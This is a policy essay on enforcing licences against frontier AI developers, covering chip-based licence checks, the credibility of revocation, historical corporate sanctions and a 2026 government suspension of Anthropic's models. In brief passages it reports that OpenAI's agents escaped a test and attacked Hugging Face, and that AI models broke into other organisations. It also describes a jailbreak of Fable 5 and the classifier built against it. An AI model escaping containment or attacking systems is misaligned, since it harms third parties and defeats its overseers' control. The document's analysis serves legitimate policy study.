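Experience with export controls suggests that even large numbers of chips can be hard to track. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in other countries. Nvidia now plans to make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

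Researchers at RAND and elsewhere have proposed building the licence into AI chips. Each chip would need a small file permitting it to run for a certain time or perform a certain number of calculations. The regulator would sign the file with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip would check the signature before doing any work. When the permission ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new file. The regulator could therefore enforce a revocation without entering the data centre, by no longer issuing new files.

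The length of each permission would determine how quickly this worked. If chips had to renew their permission every 30 days and the regulator revoked a licence the day after a renewal, the developer could keep training for another 29 days. Shorter permissions would allow a faster shutdown, but a fault in the renewal system would also stop lawful work sooner. Chips also cannot easily detect whether they are training a forbidden model or processing a hospital's scans, so cutting off a shared data centre could harm customers uninvolved in the violation.

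Chips already in use would need a software update or replacement, and a company with physical possession of a chip might find a way to disable the check. The regulator would also have to protect its secret key, because anyone who stole it could issue permissions to every chip in the system.

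## Would a regulator use revocation against a very large company?

A regulator with the legal power to revoke a licence and the technical means to enforce the order may still decide not to revoke it. Authorities have seldom taken away a very large company's permission to operate. In several well-known cases they decided against it because they feared harm to customers, staff or the wider economy. They have been much more willing to restrict part of a company's business, sometimes for years.

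### What a small chance of revocation is worth

The expected-sanction calculation for fines also applies to revocation. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $200 million. If the company believes there is no chance of revocation, the threat has no deterrent value.

Anthropic's value briefly reached $2.01 trillion on its first day of trading, according to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At the lower closing price, the same 1 in 10,000 chance of revocation would be an expected loss of about $175 million. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that it is seeking a valuation at which the expected loss would be $120 million.

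These numbers are a good argument for having the power to revoke a licence. In theory, even a very unlikely revocation could deter 200 times as much as the maximum fine under California's SB 53 would if it were certain. But a milder threat can deter even more if the company finds it more believable. The table's probabilities are only illustrations, and its suspension figure is the earlier estimate that suspending one of Anthropic's models for 135 days might cost the company $1.6 billion in profit.

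| Threat | Loss to the company | Chance | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 | $1 million | Certain | $1 million |
| Suspension of one model for 135 days | $1.6 billion | 1 in 4 | $400 million |
| Revocation | $2 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $200 million |
| Revocation | $2 trillion | None | Nothing |

The revocation figures are probably too high, because a company that lost its licence would keep its other businesses and any cash its creditors did not take.

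Even so, a threat worth $200 million would not deter an early release that added 1% to the company's value. To deter that release, the chance of losing the whole company would have to exceed 1%, however much the company was worth.

In practice, nobody can tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of revocation from zero. No regulator has dealt with 10,000 violations by trillion-dollar companies, and an executive who has never seen a large competitor lose its licence may reasonably assume that it doesn't happen.

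Revocation can become a weaker deterrent as a company grows. A company worth $20 billion that faces a 1% chance of revocation has an expected loss of $200 million. If it grows to $2 trillion, regulators may become so afraid of the consequences of closing it that the chance falls to 0.01%. The expected loss is still $200 million, but the company probably has a hundred times as much to gain from cutting corners.

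### The pyramid of sanctions

*The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a chapter of *Responsive Regulation*, gives the best-known answer to this problem. It proposes that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid and climb it one step at a time. In the chapter's example, an inspector first tries persuasion, then sends a warning letter. If the company still refuses to comply, the regulator moves to a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally revocation. The regulator stops escalating when the company starts to cooperate.

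The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there, with persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion is cheap and preserves the goodwill of managers who want to obey the law, whereas constant punishment causes resentment and spends money on court cases. But managers who care only about profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes. A regulator that starts with persuasion and gets tougher when a company cheats can deal with both kinds of manager without knowing in advance which kind it faces.

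The threat of revocation makes every lower enforcement step more persuasive. A company that ignores a warning knows it could lose its licence if it keeps refusing to comply, so it has a reason to settle early. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expected that the more severe the top sanction, the less often a regulator would need to use any of its sanctions. They called such a regulator a "benign big gun".

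They also argued that a severe sanction works badly by itself. Some agencies have no effective power except to withdraw a licence, such as a regulator that can only take a television station off the air. The public would not accept this for an ordinary offence, so the station can commit ordinary offences with little risk of punishment. Adding milder sanctions gives the regulator penalties it can actually use.

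The evidence for the theory is thinner than its influence might suggest. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues identified a group with enormous powers, including the broadcasting tribunal and the central bank, which could take over other banks. These agencies hardly ever used their powers and rarely prosecuted anyone. That fits the theory, but it would also fit if the regulators were timid and companies ignored them. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, an earlier version of the argument, Braithwaite asked how far a regulator can bluff its way to "an image of invincibility" and left the question to future fieldwork.

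The theory also assumes that the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly. A developer has to release models, file reports and admit inspectors year after year, so this assumption is reasonable for routine safety rules. The assumption fails, as it does for escalating fines, if the first serious violation is a catastrophe.

### HSBC and Pfizer

In 2012 the US government was deciding what to do about HSBC, a London-based bank that had let at least $881 million in drug money pass through its American arm. It had also concealed payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, such as Iran. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the decision from internal Treasury emails. In early September the Justice Department's money-laundering section told other agencies that it was considering seeking a guilty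 plea.

A week later, the agency that charters national banks said on a call that a guilty plea would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's US charter, the bank's licence to operate. British regulators on the call replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. Britain's finance minister had sent the Federal Reserve a similar warning the day before. In November, Attorney General Eric Holder instead offered HSBC a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would file charges but not pursue them if the bank kept its promises. HSBC admitted the violations and paid about $1.92 billion.

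Republican committee staff wrote this account while investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never formally adopted it. Holder denied that any bank was too big to jail. But the emails show that officials took the fear seriously, although they had little idea whether it was justified. A Treasury official later testified that his department had told prosecutors it could not meaningfully assess how a criminal case would affect the financial system.

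The possibility of a hearing on revoking HSBC's charter made an ordinary conviction look dangerous, even though nobody had proposed revocation. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, a severe sanction at the top is supposed to strengthen the milder ones, but here it weakened them, because a conviction would have started the revocation process. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that their example might not suit banking. A law that automatically triggered a review of an AI developer's licence after any conviction could make prosecutors reluctant to charge the developer.

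American health law contains a link of this kind. The government must exclude a company convicted of health care fraud from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programmes that pay for much of the country's medicine. In Pharmaceutical Executive, Lewis Morris, chief counsel to the health department's inspector general, said exclusion would probably be a "back-breaker" for any company, so companies negotiate rather than plead guilty. California Healthline's *Ability of Government To Ban Pharmaceutical Companies From Medicare, Medicaid* reported that at least four large drug companies had settled fraud allegations since 2001. At that time, the government had never excluded a major drug company. A former Justice Department lawyer who represented such companies said that the parties structured the settlements "very carefully" to avoid exclusion.

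In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, a record at the time, over its promotion of four drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., pleaded guilty and was excluded from federal health programmes. Reisinger (2011) notes in *Feds to Expand Use of Debarment in Health Care Sector* that the subsidiary did no business with the government anyway, and that excluding Pfizer itself would have deprived patients of important medicines such as the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

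The 2009 exclusion may have had even less effect than that, because the government may already have excluded the same subsidiary. Techdirt's *How Pfizer And The US Gov't Set Up A Fake Subsidiary* reports that the subsidiary was created on the day Pfizer and officials agreed that the subsidiary would plead guilty. That agreement probably concerned an earlier kickback case, since Drug Topics' *Pfizer to pay nearly $20 million in PBM kickback scheme* describes a permanent exclusion for the Pharmacia and Upjohn subsidiary in that case.

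The threat of exclusion clearly helped prosecutors get large settlements and promises of internal reform. It seems to have done less to prevent the offences. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*, the acting US attorney in Massachusetts complained that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws elsewhere in its business while it was settling an earlier case about another subsidiary with his office.

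Levinson (2011), then the health department's inspector general, told the Senate that some hospital systems and drug companies might believe the government would never exclude them, and might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Roy (2011), in *A Perspective on Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, used the phrase "too big to fire" for this problem. Levinson's solution was to exclude the responsible executives, which would not deprive any patient of a drug. His office had already excluded three executives of Purdue Frederick, which had misbranded the painkiller OxyContin.

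But this threat was also hard to carry out against the executives of large companies. Levinson's office had used one of its powers against owners and managers more than 30 times since 1996, mostly at small firms. In April 2011 it moved to exclude Howard Solomon, the chief executive of Forest Laboratories, a large drug company whose subsidiary had pleaded guilty. It dropped the case four months later.

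### Crown's last chance

Crown Melbourne runs the only casino in the Australian state of Victoria. In October 2021 a royal commission led by Ray Finkelstein, a former judge, found the company unsuitable to hold its licence. Crown had made money laundering easier, failed to protect problem gamblers and underpaid its casino tax. Finkelstein called its conduct illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative, but advised against cancelling the licence immediately because doing so could harm the state's economy and many innocent people, including the casino's staff.

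Victoria instead appointed a special manager, who could attend board meetings, see any document and overrule the directors. Crown had about two years to reform, after which it would automatically lose the licence unless the regulator was clearly satisfied that it had become suitable.

The automatic deadline made the threat more believable. Normally, an official has to take the unpopular step of closing a large employer, and waiting is easier. Under Victoria's arrangement, the casino would have closed if the regulator had done nothing, so Crown had to persuade the regulator to act in its favour.

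The state also raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million, and the regulator fined Crown a total of A$200 million in 2022. The investment company Blackstone bought Crown that year, and new directors and managers took over. In March 2024 the regulator decided that Crown could keep its licence. Officials and critics can reasonably disagree about whether this was a success. The company changed a great deal, but other casino operators also learned that they can be found to have committed serious misconduct without having to close for even a day.

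### Restrictions that regulators did impose

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, paid $185 million in fines in 2016 after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017. The cap would stay until the bank fixed its governance and controls. Wells Fargo's shares fell by about 9% on the next trading day.

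Wells Fargo at first told investors that the asset cap would reduce its 2018 profit by no more than $400 million, and it hoped the cap would be lifted within about a year. The cap lasted until June 2025. Over the same period, the assets of JPMorgan Chase, a larger rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion. Wells Fargo might not have grown as fast without the cap, but the cap probably cost it many billions of dollars in profit. The bank also replaced its chief executive and several directors, hired about 10,000 more people to manage risk and spent about $2.5 billion a year more on this work than in 2018.

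The cap did not end the bank's misconduct quickly. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion for mishandling loans and accounts, and some of that conduct had continued under the cap. But the Federal Reserve could keep the cap in place throughout because the cap closed no branches and froze nobody's savings, and almost all the harm was to the bank's own prospects.

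The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped Boeing's production in a similar way. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, and the FAA barred Boeing from making more than 38 of these aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing had to give the agency a plan for improving quality, and the agency tracked measures such as how much unfinished work moved down the production line.

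The cap's cost to Boeing is hard to estimate because the company made fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of the period anyway. It had slowed production to fix its problems, and a strike closed its main factories for more than seven weeks. Still, the cap was a more serious threat than the $3.1 million fine that the FAA proposed in September 2025 for safety violations that included the panel accident. The agency left in place Boeing's production certificate, which the company needed to build the aircraft normally.

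London came closer to revoking a licence. In September 2017 Transport for London, which licenses the city's minicabs, refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes. Uber had about 40,000 drivers in London, and the law let it keep operating while it appealed. By the hearing in June 2018, it had changed its managers and its policy on reporting crimes. Uber conceded that the refusal had been correct. The judge gave it a licence for 15 months, with conditions, rather than the usual five years.

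In November 2019 Transport for London refused Uber a licence again, after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other drivers' accounts for at least 14,000 trips. A second judge restored the licence in September 2020, this time for 18 months, after Uber had tightened its identity checks. Uber never had to stop operating in London, but it had to prove itself repeatedly to keep a valuable market, and it fixed problems it had previously tolerated. Short licences may be similarly useful for frontier developers, because a regulator that has to renew a licence every 15 months can ask for changes each time without building a case for revocation.

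### Does severe punishment destroy large companies?

Officials who hesitate to use revocation against a very large company often have Arthur Andersen in mind. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees. In March 2002, prosecutors charged it with obstructing an investigation of Enron, an energy company it had audited, and a jury convicted it that June. American rules bar a convicted felon from auditing listed companies, so the firm gave up its licences and the business collapsed. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm or its employees' jobs.

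Andersen was unusually fragile because its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and many large clients had left before the verdict. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined publicly traded companies convicted in federal courts between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. It argued that prosecutors' fear of repeating Andersen was largely unfounded.

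This is evidence against exaggerated fears, but it doesn't show that revocation would be harmless. Prosecutors had probably spared the companies they thought most likely to collapse, so those companies never entered Markoff's sample. Most convicted companies also kept the permissions they needed. In 2015 Citicorp, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty to conspiring to manipulate currency markets. All four survived comfortably, partly because regulators waived restrictions that the convictions would otherwise have triggered.

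Letting these banks keep their licences after conviction made it possible to punish them. The US authorities did the same in 2024 with TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case and paid about $3 billion. Its regulator capped the assets of its American banks at $434 billion and left their charters in place. Nobody predicted a global disaster, as people had in the HSBC case twelve years earlier.

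Andersen's collapse also did less damage to its clients than one might expect. The law required them to have auditors, and the four remaining large firms took over the work and hired many of Andersen's staff. But having only four large firms left made each one harder to punish. In 2005 prosecutors had evidence that one of them, KPMG, had sold illegal tax shelters, but they settled for $456 million and a deferred prosecution, reportedly in part because they did not want to leave only three. In a concentrated industry, carrying out a severe threat can therefore make the next one less believable, rather than more believable as it normally would.

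### Dependence on frontier developers

Frontier AI is also a concentrated industry, and more businesses are coming to depend on it. In September 2026, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each paid it at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. Revoking its licence would disrupt all of them at once. Governments are customers as well. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An official considering revocation might therefore hear objections from the military as well as from thousands of companies.

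Those contracts also show why the dependence may be less serious than it looks. The department has four suppliers, and most customers can switch to a rival's model after some testing and rewriting. That is much easier than replacing Lipitor, which Pfizer's patents protected. So withdrawing one developer's model might cause weeks of trouble rather than lasting harm. The regulator would still need to check that rivals had enough computers to serve the new customers. If Anthropic lost its licence, the computers it uses would become available to rivals, but only after the cloud companies that own them had rented them out again.

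Rivals are a poor substitute for a company that loses its licence if they share its fault. For example, a regulator that revoked OpenAI's licence over the Hugging Face attack would find it hard to explain why Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations, should keep its own. Revoking both licences would cause much more disruption. The threat of revocation is therefore a weaker deterrent against a bad practice that every other developer has also adopted.

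Long contracts for computing may make revocation more damaging to a developer but also make a government more reluctant to use it. Anthropic's commitments of nearly $900 billion equal about 11 years of revenue at the rate it reported for October 2026. Its partners, including Amazon and Google, rely on outside lenders to build the data centres, according to BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*. An opinion article in Common Dreams, which calls for federal licensing, reports that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion reportedly could not be cancelled. It argues that public shareholders, including ordinary households with pension funds, will now oppose any attempt to slow the company down. A revocation that left these bills unpaid could also hurt the lenders, and the government would have to worry about them much as it did about HSBC's trading partners.

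The commitments make revocation more frightening for the company and less likely to happen. But officials should in principle find it easier to temporarily suspend a rich developer than a start-up, which might not survive the suspension. If Anthropic had to pay for its computing in equal amounts over ten years, its cash, investments and share sale proceeds would cover more than two and a half years of payments, though it would have other expenses too. A regulator could suspend its best model for several months without much fear of bankrupting it.

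A limit on growth, like the one on Wells Fargo, might be an even more believable threat. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026. If a regulator had barred it from adding customers or selling more to existing ones that month, this would have cost it roughly $800 million in revenue for every month those sales would have continued. Nobody who already relied on its models would have lost access. But a limit on growth would do nothing about a danger in a model already in use, and little about a danger in a model the company was testing internally.

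A regulator can also make itself more credible by recruiting allies. Braithwaite later proposed a pyramid of "networked escalation" for powerful corporations, in which a regulator that cannot win alone brings in more allies at each step. For AI, these allies might include cloud companies, insurers, large customers and foreign governments. Several could put pressure on a developer without closing it, and some could act sooner than a court.

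Politics could strengthen or weaken the threat of revocation. The Trump administration has already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so developers know that the government will sometimes interrupt a very valuable AI service. But a company may conclude that good relations with the White House protect it better than safety testing does. The threat encourages care only if the company expects the regulator to revoke licences for carelessness.

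Public anger after a disaster would probably overcome many of the usual objections to revocation, as it did with Andersen after Enron collapsed. Executives may therefore find it believable that they would lose their licence after a catastrophe. They have much less reason to expect revocation for a skipped test or a late report, when nobody has been hurt and the punishment would harm thousands of customers. Those are the violations a regulator most needs to deter before a catastrophe, and a fine, a growth limit or the suspension of one model is likely to be a more credible threat against them.

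## What did companies do when governments shut off their AI or online services?

Governments have been more willing to switch off one of a very large company's services than to close the company. Since 2023, authorities in Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the United States have interrupted access to well-known AI models, and a Brazilian judge blocked the social network X for more than five weeks. Each time, the company gave the authorities at least part of what they wanted, and the service came back.

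| Service | Access stopped | Access returned | Days | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 | Added privacy notices, an opt-out and an age question |
| X, Brazil | 30 August 2024 | 8 October 2024 | 39 | Blocked accounts, paid fines, named a representative |
| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 | Restricted the editing of photographs |
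| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 | The same |
| Fable 5, worldwide | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 | Added a filter and promised to work with the government |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had leaked some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier. The authority also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, or any way of keeping young children off ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. In April the authority set conditions, and OpenAI met enough of them to restore access before the end of the month. It published a fuller privacy notice, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age.

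These changes required little of OpenAI. It did not have to retrain its model, and a child could get past the age check by lying. But the notice and the objection form stayed in place after the block ended, and they covered the rest of Europe as well as Italy.

OpenAI's Italian income was too small to explain why it moved so fast. The company later put its revenue there at about €750,000 for the relevant period. It probably cared more about the rest of Europe, where other data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks of the block. Ignoring the Italian order could also have brought a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, so the threat of a fine added to the pressure from the block.

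The same authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, largely over its conduct in ChatGPT's first months. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The authority's earlier suspension of ChatGPT took effect in a day and produced changes in four weeks, while the fine took 21 months to arrive and cost OpenAI only lawyers' fees. This comparison slightly understates how well fines can work, since by December 2024 OpenAI had already fixed some of what the authority was punishing.

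### X in Brazil and Grok in Asia

X's dispute with Brazil is a better test in one respect, because Brazil tried fines first and they failed. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to block accounts he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and let its fines build up to about 18 million reais ($3.3 million). In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened its local representative with arrest. On 30 August he ordered X blocked throughout Brazil, where it had about 20 million users. Within about three weeks the company began to give in, and it eventually paid 28.6 million reais in fines.

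But Moraes also pressured X by freezing the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet company that Elon Musk also controls, and by taking some of the money for the fines directly from the two companies' accounts. X also did not comply fully, and in February 2025 Moraes ordered it to pay another 8.1 million reais for withholding data about a user. Still, after defying fines for months, X changed course within weeks of losing a large market.

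The Grok case is harder to interpret. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January, the day before Indonesia blocked Grok. On 14 January, three days after Malaysia blocked it, X announced that Grok would stop editing images to put real people in revealing clothing, even for paying subscribers.

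By then X was also under pressure from much bigger markets, so the blocks may have had little to do with the change. Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's Attorney General opened another on 14 January. When Reuters reporters tested Grok after the change, later that month, it still produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even when they told it that the person in the photograph did not consent.

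### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reported it to senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

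The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company was given 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier warning of any threat to national security. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official who accused the company of not taking the concerns seriously enough, and a source close to Anthropic who said it had never refused to fix anything.

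On either account, officials first made an informal request and Anthropic left the model online. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to a foreign national anywhere without a government licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

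The government had not technically ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted one anyway and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could not comply without one. That seems plausible, since they had just asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 altogether.

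Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited the danger of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models. Lutnick did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House asked him on 18 June what evidence he had of this danger, whether other models on the market had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Two of them, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, soon sponsored bills that would give the government statutory power to suspend models.

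Anthropic disputed the danger as well as the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's stronger model, which is a much more alarming claim. The government has not published evidence for it. Anthropic has published its own test results, though it had an obvious interest in the outcome.

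### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, three days after the order, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. Some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak revealed nothing dangerous, the public got a slightly less useful model and very little extra safety.

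Anthropic's promises may matter more. It agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of this extended its existing work with government testers, which had been going on for nearly two years. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the products were back where they had been before the order, and the main difference was a closer relationship with the White House.

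Anthropic had several reasons to settle quickly besides the lost sales. The letter had threatened criminal penalties. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials turning off its models again, could have obstructed the sale. Anthropic also already believed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A company with no share sale coming and no sympathy for regulation might have gone to court instead.

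### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. The figures it gave investors work out to an average of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of that, and customers moved half of this spending to Anthropic's older models, 19 days offline would have cost about $170 million in revenue. Both proportions are guesses, and the models had been on sale for only three days, so the true figure could easily be much lower. Even a tenth of this estimate would be 17 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53.

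The episode does not seem to have hurt investors' view of Anthropic for long. The Tech Portal put the company's value at the IPO price at about $1.1 trillion, up from $965 billion in a May funding round. The forecasting company FutureSearch ran its financial model of Anthropic before and after the controls ended to estimate their effect. Its median forecast for the company's value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic forecast rose from about $627 billion to roughly $720 billion, which suggests that investors' main worry was a long ban.

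Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that similar government action could happen again and could seriously harm its reputation, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The shutdown also affected people who had no part in the dispute. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off, and several European politicians saw the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American models.

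### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing before release, but the final version made testing voluntary.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. The order states that this section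 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That sentence did not prevent the June shutdown, because Lutnick relied on export control law, and another section of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. So a developer can legally decline the review, but the government can still use a different law to take its model off the market.

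Officials finished the detailed framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes people who attended the briefings as saying that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. These conditions would cover internal use, which a rule about public release would not. But the framework excludes open models, which nobody can recall after release.

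The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary only in name. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, cites the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

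In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains how developers can come under pressure to take part without any legal duty to do so. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps to choose who gets early access, so a company that takes part may gain an advantage over one that doesn't. Reddy says a developer could still decline, betting that the government won't escalate, but thinks this unlikely after June.

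A White House official told reporters that the completed framework is voluntary, The Next Web reports. That is legally correct, since no statute or regulation requires a developer to submit a model, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists developers' freedom to stay out as a possible gap in the scheme. But another official said in June that any future model reaching the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

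Critics have the stronger argument about the summer of 2026. Two of the leading developers needed the government's agreement before they could sell their best models freely, which is most of what a deployment licence does. But the arrangement lacks other things a licensing law would normally provide, such as published conditions, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. Without them, a developer cannot know how safe a model must be, and an administration could more easily use the process against companies it dislikes.

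### Did the shutdowns deter anyone?

All of these companies acted while they were losing access to a market or after they had lost it. Their responses show that a shutdown can make a rich company negotiate, sometimes within days. But these cases contain little evidence that fear of a shutdown had made any company more careful beforehand.

The companies also made fairly small concessions. A privacy notice, an extra filter or a payment of a few million dollars harms a company much less than continued exclusion, so it is unsurprising that they agreed. None of them had to abandon a model or give up a year's lead over its rivals, and a company facing a demand like that might fight much longer.

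OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the June order influenced a company it did not apply to. An industry analyst had predicted in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. But the government had also asked OpenAI to wait, and it might have agreed even without Anthropic's example. The following month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The shutdown of a rival's model evidently did not make OpenAI careful enough about its own experiments, perhaps because the order concerned the release of a capable model and included no sign that officials would punish careless testing.

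Anthropic lost Fable 5 after three days despite careful testing. Before the release, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The loss supports the worry that good relations with the White House protect a developer better than testing does. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also make developers less open with the government about their models.

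Anthropic's history with the administration makes the lesson even less clear. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated in that dispute, but an appeals court upheld the label in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June order, but other developers may still suspect that it was.

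The letter that ended the shutdown included a threat that does depend on Anthropic's conduct. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include reporting malicious activity and addressing security risks in the two models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic has good reason to believe him. But the commitments also include working with the government on "protocols", which an earlier letter had mentioned without describing (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), so outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether the company is keeping its promises, or whether it would have done the same things without the threat.

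## Who at an AI company could be sent to prison, and for what?

Under American export control law, anyone who wilfully disobeyed Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic could have gone to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors would have had a fairly simple case against an executive who read the letter and left the models online. It would be much harder to convict an executive whose AI system broke into another company's computers, because the break-in may have happened without anyone at the developer wanting it.

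### The guilty mind

A serious crime usually requires a human act and a guilty mind, meaning the person intended, knew or ignored something they shouldn't have. An AI system can do things that would be crimes if a person did them, but it is not a legal person, so a court cannot convict it. Prosecutors have to find a human who acted with the state of mind the offence requires.

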